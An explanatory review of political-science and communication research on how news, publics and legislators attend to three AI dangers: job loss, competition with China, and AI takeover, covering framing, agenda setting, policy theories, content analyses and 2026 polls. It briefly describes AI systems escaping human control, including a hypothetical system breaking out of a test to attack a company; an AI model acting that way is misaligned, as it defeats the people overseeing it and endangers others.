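# Public and political attention to AI danger: job loss, competition with China and AI takeover

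## What salience and framing mean, and the three accounts of AI danger

Political scientists and communication researchers study how much attention journalists, citizens and politicians give to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), which dangers they have in mind, and whether their attention leads to laws. Much of the debate is about three dangers: that AI will take away people's work and income, that the United States will fall behind China in building it, and that AI systems will escape human control and disempower or kill people, known as AI takeover. A voter who fears for her job and a senator who fears China may read the same announcement of a new AI model and want different things from the government. Most of the research is American, and its concepts, which are decades older than current AI systems, come from studies of election campaigns, environmental policy, crime and nuclear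 power.

### Salience and concern

Salience is how much attention an issue gets relative to other issues, regardless of what people think about it. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the issue directly. The two often differ. For example, a homeowner may say she is very worried about a house fire if asked, but when asked what has been on her mind this week, she mentions the mortgage, her son's exams and a noise in the car. Because fire has low salience for her despite her high concern, she spends Saturday dealing with the car and doesn't buy a smoke alarm.

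Survey questions differ in the same way. "How worried are you about AI?" measures concern, and a respondent can give the strongest answer for as many issues as she likes. "What is the most important problem facing the country?", which the polling company Gallup has asked Americans for decades, measures salience, because respondents have to choose one problem over the others. In newspapers and legislatures, researchers usually measure salience by the share of articles, hearings or speeches that deal with an issue. A politician who looks only at concern may expect voters to reward action that they will barely notice. It is also a mistake to read low salience as indifference, since the homeowner does care about fire and would put it at the top of her list as soon as she saw smoke in the kitchen.

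### Frames

*Framing* (Entman 1993) gives the standard definition: to frame is to choose some aspects of a situation and make them prominent in a text so as to promote one reading of it. A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though many texts contain only some of these elements. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

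Entman illustrates the effect of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 certain deaths, 22 percent chose it. The two descriptions were numerically identical, but rival accounts of AI danger make different claims about the world, so the size of the effect does not carry over to them. Counts of frames in news articles are evidence of what readers encountered, but Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, who bring their own settled ideas to what they read.

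Entman also uses the word salience, but for how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. This differs from the salience of an issue relative to other issues. A newspaper that prints one article about AI in a month gives the issue little salience, even if the word "extinction" is prominent in the headline.

The three accounts of AI danger, set out as frames, look like this:

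| Frame | Who is harmed | Who is to blame | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Workers whose tasks AI can do, and people about to enter those jobs | Employers who replace staff, and the companies that sell them the systems | Income support, retraining, taxes on automation, limits on replacing workers |
| China | The United States and its allies, in wealth and military power | The Chinese government, and domestic rules that slow American companies | Faster development, export controls on advanced chips, lighter regulation |
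| Takeover | Potentially everyone | Companies that build systems they cannot reliably control, and governments that let them | Safety tests, licensing, a slowdown or pause, international agreements |

The moral judgement also differs: unfairness in the job-loss frame, weakness towards a rival in the China frame, and recklessness in the takeover frame. The frames conflict most in the last column, where the recommendation is usually speed in the China frame and restraint in the takeover frame. Speakers also mix frames. Someone who argues that rivalry with China will push companies to skip safety tests combines a cause from the China frame with a harm from the takeover frame, and a researcher who sorts speeches by frame has to decide how to classify that argument.

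Takeover is easy to confuse with misuse and existential risk. Misuse means that a person does harm with an AI system that is doing what they want, for instance by having it help design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. A takeover involves a system acting against the wishes of the people who are supposed to control it. Existential risk is a wider term for any threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, including nuclear war, asteroid impacts and catastrophic misuse of AI as well as takeover. Positive answers to a survey question about "human extinction from AI" therefore include some from respondents who are thinking of terrorists or war, and the question may miss others who expect people to survive a takeover.

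### Agenda setting and the Chapel Hill study

Agenda setting is the process by which issues that get attention in one place, such as the news, come to get it in another, such as the public or the legislature. In the field's founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and kept only people who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate, reasoning that these voters would be the most open to campaign information. Each voter named the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The question began by asking what people were "most concerned about", but it measured salience because it allowed only two or three answers.

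Over nearly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected political coverage from the nine outlets that supplied almost all the town's political news: four newspapers from nearby Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They sorted the stories and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories, and separated major stories from minor ones by length and position. Then they compared how much the news and the voters emphasized each of the main campaign issues. The correlation was +.967 for major stories and +.979 for minor ones, on a scale where +1 means the two sets of priorities correspond perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

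These numbers are unusually high for social science and call for some caution. The paper's tables list only five substantive issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a correlation over so few points can easily come out high. The paper also compares voters as a group with the news as a group, so it cannot show that any particular reader took her priorities from the newspaper she read. The correlation for major stories also varied by outlet, from .89 for NBC to .63 for CBS and .30 for *Time*. A second test is perhaps more informative. Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that people notice only what their party talks about.

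Even a perfect correlation would not show which way the influence ran. The news may have shaped the voters' priorities, editors may have printed what they knew their readers cared about, or voters and editors may both have been responding to the same events, above all the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda setting, but argued that it was still the most likely explanation. Few voters could observe national politics except through the news, and earlier studies had found journalists' sense of what matters to be far from their audiences'. Five of the nine outlets were also national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill, so the town's voters could hardly have dictated the coverage. This is a good argument against the possibility that editors were following their readers. How much voters depend on the news, however, varies by issue, since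 people can learn about rising prices or a wave of layoffs without a newspaper.

The three AI dangers differ in how directly people can experience them. A translator who loses clients to AI experiences job loss first-hand. Almost nobody has first-hand experience of the technological race with China, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. If McCombs and Shaw are right about why the news has influence, public attention to takeover should follow the news more closely than public attention to job loss does.

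A single snapshot of coverage and opinion cannot show which changed first, so later researchers followed both over time or ran experiments in which they chose what people watched. One of the experimental papers, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, described the first wave of follow-up studies as a source of "considerable confusion", with scholars divided over the direction of cause and over whether anyone had shown a media effect at all. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) write in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the field also widened from asking which issues are prominent to asking which attributes of an issue are, which brought it close to the study of framing. The question about attributes is at least as important for AI, because the total amount of coverage can stay level while its subject shifts from extinction to electricity bills.

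Public attention can in turn influence what legislators pay attention to. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarises a 2024 study by Schiff which found that attention in Congress followed public attention to AI on social media when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethical side.

### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

Agenda setting is about how attention travels between places. It has little to say about how long attention lasts, which was the interest of the economist Anthony Downs. Watching the sudden American enthusiasm for the environment around 1970, Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages:

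1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, or something else, suddenly alert the public, which also believes that society can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People discover that a solution needs a great deal of money and real sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
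4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and by now a newer issue is usually in its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, while the agencies and programmes that the government founded at the peak carry on.

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack lasting excitement. Job loss from AI fits this description fairly well, at least while most people keep their jobs and enjoy cheaper services. AI takeover fits badly because no minority is suffering from it yet and the prospect is dramatic. Competition with China is hard to fit because Downs was writing about domestic problems.

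If attention to AI danger follows this cycle, it should jump after a dramatic event, fall as the costs of action become clear even though the danger remains, and settle above its old level. Steady growth over many years would be evidence against the cycle, as would a decline that began before anyone had seriously discussed costs.

Downs relied on his impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, with defence peaking in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. The peaks came during the height of public concern or just after it. In a group of areas including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 percent greater after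 the peak than before it. The exact figure deserves little weight, because areas that peaked in the 1940s have only seven earlier years for comparison, but the general finding agrees with Downs's fifth stage. The study measured government activity, and public interest may well have dropped further.

### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in 1984 why legislators act on some problems and ignore others that are just as serious. His answer, now called the multiple streams framework, separates three kinds of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the public mood. The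 streams run largely independently. A law becomes possible when a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress the role of policy entrepreneurs, who spend time, energy and money connecting a solution they favour to a problem that has gained attention.

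A focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem, can open a policy window but does not always do so. Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that the same kind of event can have very different effects, depending on existing public interest, how clear its causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. When an AI system breaks out of a test and attacks a real company, the event is clear to a security engineer, but most voters may find its cause obscure and its harm slight.

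For AI, the framework predicts a loose connection between attention and law. A surge of worry about takeover should produce no law if no workable bill exists or the governing party is opposed, while a danger with less public attention could produce one quickly if a draft already exists. The framework also predicts that advocates will attach measures they have long wanted to whatever danger is in the news. Its weakness is that almost any outcome fits it afterwards, because a scholar can always say that one of the streams was missing. DeLeo and colleagues, who counted 334 articles applying the framework between 2014 and 2022, acknowledge the complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. A fair test on AI would have to establish which proposals and political support existed before the event, and only then look at what passed.

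### Baumgartner and Jones on stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain why most policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously. They called their explanation punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) identifies limited attention as the root cause. Congress and the president can take up just a few issues at a time, so the government can deal with thousands at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists. When one interest dominates such a community, it forms a policy monopoly, which rests on a simple and attractive policy image. Criticism meets resistance, and policy changes in small steps.

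The monopoly breaks when the issue's image changes. American nuclear power had a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, but this began to collapse once opponents tied nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. As new participants join, each makes it easier for the next, and a modest event can set off a very large change. Crime policy followed this pattern. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which was the primary cause, the same problem as in the Chapel Hill study but with Congress as an additional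 factor.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts a long period in which technology companies and a few expert officials shape policy while AI's image is one of progress, followed by a burst of activity out of proportion to the event that triggers it. News coverage, public priorities and hearings should climb together during the burst. Frames matter because they compete to supply AI's image. The job-loss and takeover frames undermine the image of progress, whereas the China frame can protect it by presenting the companies as a national asset. The theory also predicts that campaigners who fail in one place will try another, so if Congress blocks a bill, they should turn to the state legislatures. It does not predict when the burst will come, so a quiet decade would not refute it. A large change in AI law without an earlier change in AI's image would be much harder to explain under the theory.

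## How news coverage divides among the dangers of AI

Baumgartner and Jones expect policy to change when an issue's public image changes. News coverage is a convenient record of AI's public image because articles are dated, archived and searchable. Researchers were sorting AI articles by subject and tone well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Stories about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity have been a small minority of AI coverage in every count, though their exact share depends a good deal on which total the researcher divides by.

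Suppose a group of newspapers printed 1,000 articles about AI in one year and 10,000 a few years later, while articles about AI takeover rose from 50 to 300. Takeover coverage would have grown sixfold but fallen from 5 percent of AI coverage to 3 percent, so a campaigner could truthfully cite the growth and a critic the decline. If the newspapers printed 100,000 articles on all subjects in each of the two years, takeover's share of all news would have risen from 0.05 percent to 0.3 percent.

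Only the last pair of figures measures salience. The share of AI coverage measures how a typical article portrays AI. In the example, AI takeover became more salient while the typical portrayal of AI became less frightening. The main studies report shares of AI coverage, so they are better evidence of how AI is portrayed than of how salient each danger is.

### How researchers count frames

The balance a study finds between AI's benefits and costs can depend heavily on which outlets it samples. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and found that 46 percent mainly stressed AI's benefits and 37 percent its costs. But 100 of the articles came from the *Wall Street Journal*, a business paper, where 58 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 38 percent in the *New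 York Times* and 29 percent in the *Washington Post*. If each paper counted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42 percent to 40. Either weighting is reasonable, since the *Journal* did publish more about AI but few people read all three papers.

Paywalls also distort samples. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) could download only 42,853 of the 163,314 articles they had selected, because most of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Free news sites are therefore overrepresented in their results.

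The easiest way to find a frame in a set of articles is to search for keywords. In *Contending Frames*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) counted an article as using a competition frame if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". A computer can apply this rule to millions of articles, and anyone can repeat the count. But the rule misses stories that describe a rivalry in other words, and it includes stories about a "battle" between two phone makers. It also doesn't distinguish writers who fear an arms race from those who think the idea is silly. The keyword "AI" is itself ambiguous. Nieman Lab's *"AI" discourse as misinformation* includes the complaint that journalists use it both for generative AI, which produces text and images, and for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical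 system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

Hand coding avoids many of these mistakes. Trained coders read each article and answer written questions about it, and researchers check how often the coders agree. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code 40 variables, mostly with an alpha above 0.80. But hand-coded samples tend to be small, which makes estimates for rare frames imprecise. In a sample of 208 articles, a frame that appears in 3 percent of coverage turns up about six times, and two articles more or less would change the estimate by a third. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because coders trained on the same flawed definition will make the same mistake.

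A topic model groups words that writers use in similar contexts, and researchers name the groups afterwards instead of choosing categories in advance. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) applied a recent version to 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and to about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. They kept only the text within two sentences of an AI term, which averaged 84 words per article. They then represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and searched for a set of building blocks that the algorithm could combine to reconstruct every word's list.

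The newspaper topics included "Job Replacement", with nearest words such as "replace" and "displacing", and "China Rising", with "geopolitical" and "tightening". The topic "X-risk Campaigns" had both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" among its nearest words, so it mixed AI takeover with weapons that armies would use deliberately. The clearest takeover topic in the published selection, with "take over" and "wipe out", came from Twitter.

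A topic is not a full frame in Entman's sense, because a cluster of words contains no cause, judgement or remedy. Anthis and colleagues accept this and describe their topics as semantic building blocks that speakers can combine in different ways. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* combines computer analysis with hand coding in its study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets.

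Newer studies use a language model to code the articles. The researchers give it each article and definitions of the categories, and compare its answers with people's on a sample of the articles. They report precision (P), the proportion of the items the model put in a category that belong there, and recall (R), the proportion of the items belonging in a category that the model put there. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only if both are high.

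Rare frames are a particular problem for this method. Suppose a model finds 80 percent of the takeover articles in the invented newspapers and mislabels 2 percent of the other AI articles as takeover articles. In the first year it would count 59 takeover articles (40 of the 50 real ones and 19 others), or 5.9 percent of AI coverage. In the later year it would count 434 (240 real ones and 194 others), or 4.3 percent. The researcher would overestimate takeover coverage in both years and underestimate its decline, and 45 percent of the later year's "takeover" articles would be about something else.

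Models can sort news coverage more accurately into broad categories, but the results are less useful to readers. In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose among 31 narrow kinds of harm. Its F1 score was only 0.60, even after they merged these into larger groups. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used just seven categories, and the score rose to 0.90. However, one of the seven combines ordinary malfunctions with human extinction, and another combines job losses with environmental damage and the race between AI developers. Even accurate sorting into these categories therefore can't show how much of the coverage was about AI takeover.

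### Counts from before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2017) used keywords and measures of sentiment to track 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. Anthis and colleagues summarise their findings as growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found mostly business and technology stories, in which benefits came up more often than risks.

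Imbrie and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They searched American national, trade and newswire sources from 2012 to 2020, found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, and looked for four frames:

- **Competition**, in which AI is a race between countries, companies or other rivals (1,702 occurrences).
- **World Without Work**, in which AI replaces human labour (688).
- **Economic Gold Rush**, in which AI creates enormous wealth (670).
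- **Killer Robots**, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human supervision (480).

Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, used any of the frames. Many of the rest reported on AI companies' activities, such as their financial results, without comment on what AI might do to society. Others probably described a danger in words that were not on the lists, so the true proportion without a frame is likely somewhat lower than 97.4 percent.

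The study provides only weak evidence that competition with China was the most common of the three accounts of AI danger. The Competition frame covers commercial rivalry as well as rivalry between states, and these articles mentioned Google more often than any other organisation. The publication table also shows that three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or 30 percent. Companies' announcements of an advantage over other companies have little to do with China. The Killer Robots count is a similarly imprecise measure of attention to AI takeover, because its keywords included "laws of war" as well as "existential risk" and "threat to humanity".

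The frequency of each frame also varied widely between outlets. Killer Robots was the rarest frame overall, but it was the most common of the four in the *New York Times*, with 121 occurrences, compared with 105 for Competition and 79 for World Without Work. Readers of the *Times* would therefore have had a different impression of AI coverage from readers of company announcements.

Job-loss stories became more numerous even as their share of AI coverage fell, because other AI stories multiplied faster. World Without Work peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, but 301 of its 688 occurrences (44 percent) came in 2020, when it made up 0.5 percent of AI articles. Killer Robots also peaked as a share in 2015, when campaigners for a ban on such weapons were especially active, and had fallen to 0.2 percent by 2020.

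The three-newspaper study by Vicsek and colleagues was published in 2026, but it covers articles from July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. Coverage had peaked in 2019 and declined, and did not surge until 2023. Fear of massive job losses appeared in five of the 208 articles, and the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence appeared in only a few. The most common complaint was that AI did not work very well, which appeared in some form in 53 percent of the articles. Around a quarter raised bias and inequality, and a similar number raised power and regulation. Journalists very rarely used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and when they did, it was usually to criticise them as hype.

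### Which harms the news reported from 2022 to 2024

The 27-country study begins in January 2022 and ends in October 2024, so it takes in the arrival of ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction that followed. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles only. GPT-4o identified 16,312 that reported at least one harm from AI, and the researchers calculated how many of these contained each kind:

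| Kind of harm | Share of articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, including economic harm and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
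| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic harm appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles that reported any harm, three and a half times as many as existential risk. This category includes unstable financial markets as well as lost jobs, so the ratio of job-loss stories to takeover stories was probably a little lower. Of all 42,853 AI articles that the researchers downloaded, about 9.6 percent reported economic harm and about 2.8 percent reported existential risk. The model's modest accuracy makes all of these figures rough, but the gap between economic and existential harm is wide enough that it would probably remain if the coding were more accurate.

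None of the six categories covers falling behind China. Studies that count harms generally have this limitation. People who worry about competition with China mainly fear having too little AI, or having it too late, and to a person or model working through a list of AI harms, that doesn't look like one.

Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more often than left-leaning outlets (9.1 percent of their articles on AI harms against 6.8 percent) and environmental harm less often (0.7 percent against 2.4 percent). Allaham and colleagues took the outlets' political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Part of the difference in existential risk coverage may come from geography. Existential risk was more common in European articles than worldwide (9.0 percent against 7.2 percent), and right-leaning outlets supplied 12.1 percent of the European articles while left-leaning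 outlets supplied only 2.5 percent.

The second study avoids this problem by comparing outlets of different political leanings within the United States. Allaham and colleagues collected 12,385 articles reporting harm from six countries over the same months, of which 7,893 came from 69 American outlets. The category that includes job losses, environmental damage and the AI race appeared in 25.7 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets, 36.7 percent from left-leaning outlets and 40.2 percent from centre-right outlets. Misuse of AI appeared more often on the right (43.1 percent) than on the left (36.2 percent). In these articles, right-leaning outlets often objected to "woke" AI, and left-leaning outlets to AI that pushes a far-right agenda.

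When left-leaning American outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they tended to give examples of incompetence, such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that could annihilate humanity or escape its control. This agrees with the 27-country figures and suggests that the takeover frame was, if anything, slightly more common in right-leaning news in 2022–2024. However, the researchers gave examples of the contrast without counting how often it appeared, and the right-leaning outlets contributed only about 460 articles.

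### The first half of 2026

The most recent figures come from CARMA, which monitors the media for corporate communications departments. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Positive coverage fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, while negative coverage rose 15 points to 28 percent.

The top four narratives were, in order, AI as a "productivity miracle", the need for guardrails, AI as a "trusted partner", and an AI arms race driven by rivalry between the United States and China. Sanchis also tracked "AI will replace you", "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat", but none of these made the top four. The leading objections to AI were a broad group of ethical concerns (32 percent), job losses (13 percent), monopoly power (9 percent) and military use (8 percent). Takeover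 was not listed as a separate objection. Loss of human oversight was the dominant risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons replaced it in 2026.

In these figures, China ranked ahead of both job loss and takeover in early 2026. I trust that ordering more than the exact percentages, but neither very much. A share of objections is not the same as a share of articles, and an author may call for guardrails because they fear a takeover. "Ethical concerns" is also so vague that it could include almost anything.

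A search found no counts of news stories about AI takeover, job loss or competition with China for the second half of 2026. Figures for the first half cannot be used instead, because a few dramatic weeks can considerably change the share of stories about each danger.

### Doom stories or uncritical business news

Some critics say that the press frightens people with stories of robots and extinction. The Columbia Journalism Review collected examples from the months after ChatGPT's release, including a headline about a "scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you". Morris (2026), in *VET*, writes that American media present "polarized caricatures" of AI, including "AI Doom", hype, denial and a calmer view of AI as normal technology.

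Other critics say the press repeats what companies tell it. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the 30 studies they examined.

Morris proposes categories for coverage but doesn't count how much falls into each. For the claim about caricatures, she cites Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), who distinguish four narratives in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*: one about existential risk, an "effective accelerationist" one that favours rapid development, one about immediate harms to society, and one that balances the risks. Their article is a commentary, and according to the Hertie School, where one of them works, it calls for empirical research into the forces behind these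 narratives. The list is useful, but it can't show that any one narrative dominates the news.

The counts that do exist measure rather different things, and only the first two rows here use all the AI articles in the sample as the base:

| Study and period | Percentages are of | Takeover or nearest category | Job loss or nearest category | China or nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues, 2012–2020 | AI articles | 0.4% (killer robots) | 0.5% | 1.4% (all competition) |
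| Vicsek and colleagues, 2021–2022 | Articles mainly about AI | A few articles | 2.4% (mass job loss) | No figure |
| Allaham and colleagues (27 countries), 2022–2024 | Articles reporting harm | 7.2% (existential risk) | 25.3% (all economic harm) | No figure |
| Sanchis, January–June 2026 | Objections to AI | Not listed | 13% | Not listed; arms race was the fourth most common narrative |

These figures show that doom stories do not dominate the coverage. Even among articles that reported some harm, only about one in 14 mentioned existential risk at the time when warnings of extinction were newest.

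A better version of the claim is about what people read. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that an essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared, and quotes journalists who say that threats draw readers. Content analyses count every article equally, however many people read it. If each of the 300 takeover articles in the later year of the invented example had five times as many readers as each other AI article, takeover would account for 13 percent of the reading instead of 3 percent. That would be a large correction, but takeover would still be far from dominating what people read about AI. Averages over several years could also hide weeks when takeover was the main AI story, and the 27-country study gives a single average for 34 months.

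The accusation of uncritical business coverage is better supported on subject matter, since many AI articles are about products, investments and company results. Anthis and colleagues found that the newspapers they studied gave relatively more space than Twitter to the components of AI systems, such as smart speakers, and less to social issues. Coders for the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 percent of 498 articles positive and 32 percent neutral. But the study included only articles about AI in companies, so it cannot show how much of all AI news is about business.

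The claim that coverage is uncritical is harder to defend. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o classified 32,439 articles as discussing some effect of AI, good or bad, and about half of those (16,312) as mentioning at least one harm. Vicsek and colleagues found that statements of disappointment in AI were more common than grandiose promises, which were usually confined to a sentence or two from someone in the industry. The articles they studied predate ChatGPT, and later evidence is mixed. They cite some studies in which risks got more emphasis after its release and one in which positive coverage still prevailed, but note that most of this newer work analyses only headlines or parts of articles.

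When news coverage resembles company publicity, the choice of sources seems to matter most. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71 percent of articles using only sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted no such sources. Some of this gap must reflect the kind of story, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and a reporter covering a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Still, only 52 of the 208 articles relied entirely on interested sources, and 21 percent of those stressed drawbacks more than benefits because the journalists added their own criticism.

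The frequency of coverage is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Conor Smyth, an economics student, argues in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss* that the press is mishandling the story of AI taking graduates' jobs, and that AI has taken far fewer jobs than the public might believe. A content analysis can establish how often journalists wrote about job loss, but checking whether they exaggerated it would require comparing their articles with employment data.

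## How the public ranks the dangers of AI

Polls in the autumn of 2026 seemed to contradict each other about how much AI mattered to Americans. In October, 1 percent of Americans told Gallup that the advance of technology was the country's most important problem. The same month, 44 percent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote. After the midterm elections of 3 November, CNN reported that 56 percent of voters had called AI data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, a crucial or major factor in how they voted.

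One voter could have given all three answers without changing her opinions. Suppose a woman in Ohio worries mostly about the price of groceries. When a pollster asks her for the country's biggest problem, she says "prices". When another asks her to rate a list of issues, she rates AI as very important, along with health care, schools and half a dozen others. A week before the election, she hears that a company wants to build a data centre near her town, and on election day she agrees that data centres were a major factor in her vote.

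### How the question decides the answer

Gallup (2026) asks people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list of answers. This is the strictest of the poll formats because respondents have to think of AI without a reminder. In the October results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 percent named technology, 1 percent named unemployment or jobs, and almost nobody named China. People may give more than one answer, and the October answers add up to 137 percent.

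The open question probably undercounts AI, however, because people tend to name a problem rather than its cause, which may be AI. A man who complains about his electricity bill is counted under the cost of living even if he blames a data centre for it. If everyone who named unemployment had AI in mind, the two October answers would still add up to only about 2 percent, but nobody knows how many of the people who named prices or the economy were thinking partly of AI.

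Other pollsters ask people to choose one issue from a list. In an NBC News poll in October, 3 percent of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. AI came last with 1 percent, according to webinar remarks by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). A list reminds people that an issue exists, but a single choice records only their top issue, so AI would score zero even if every voter ranked it second.

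Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the 3 percent who picked data centres is more impressive than it looks. It says that nobody would have picked them in 2024, and that voters mainly complain that they raise electricity prices, which are part of the cost of living, the top concern in the same poll. The first point is fair, but the second would let supporters of almost any cause claim some of the cost-of-living answers as their own.

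Pew Research Center (2026) used a third format, asking registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked 11th, with 44 percent calling it very important, just behind gun policy (45 percent) and far behind the economy (84 percent). Voters could call any number of issues very important, and the average voter did so for about eight (the 16 percentages add up to 823). The rank is therefore more useful to a politician than the percentage, which on its own could make AI seem like a higher priority for voters than it is.

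The exit-poll question has the same weakness. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. About nine in ten voters called corruption and the cost of living major factors, according to exit-poll results published by CBS News (2026). The CNN, CBS and NBC reports all draw on one survey, the Voter Poll by the research firm SSRS, so they should not be counted as three separate findings. ABC, Fox News and the Associated Press (AP) also shared that survey, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 United States elections*.

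That survey also asked voters for their single top issue. It covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to Newsbeast's *Δημοσκόπηση AP*, a Greek report on the survey. The remaining three in ten chose crime, health care, immigration or another issue.

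A second problem with the 56 percent is that the question was about data centres rather than AI itself. In August 2026 a group of survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and found that 65 percent opposed having them in their communities. The researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that when respondents explained their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. CBS did find that voters' opinions of data centres were connected with their wider opinions of AI. Still, most people who object to a data centre seem to do so because of what it would do to their water, their bills or their view, so the exit poll is poor evidence of how many voters fear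 an AI takeover.

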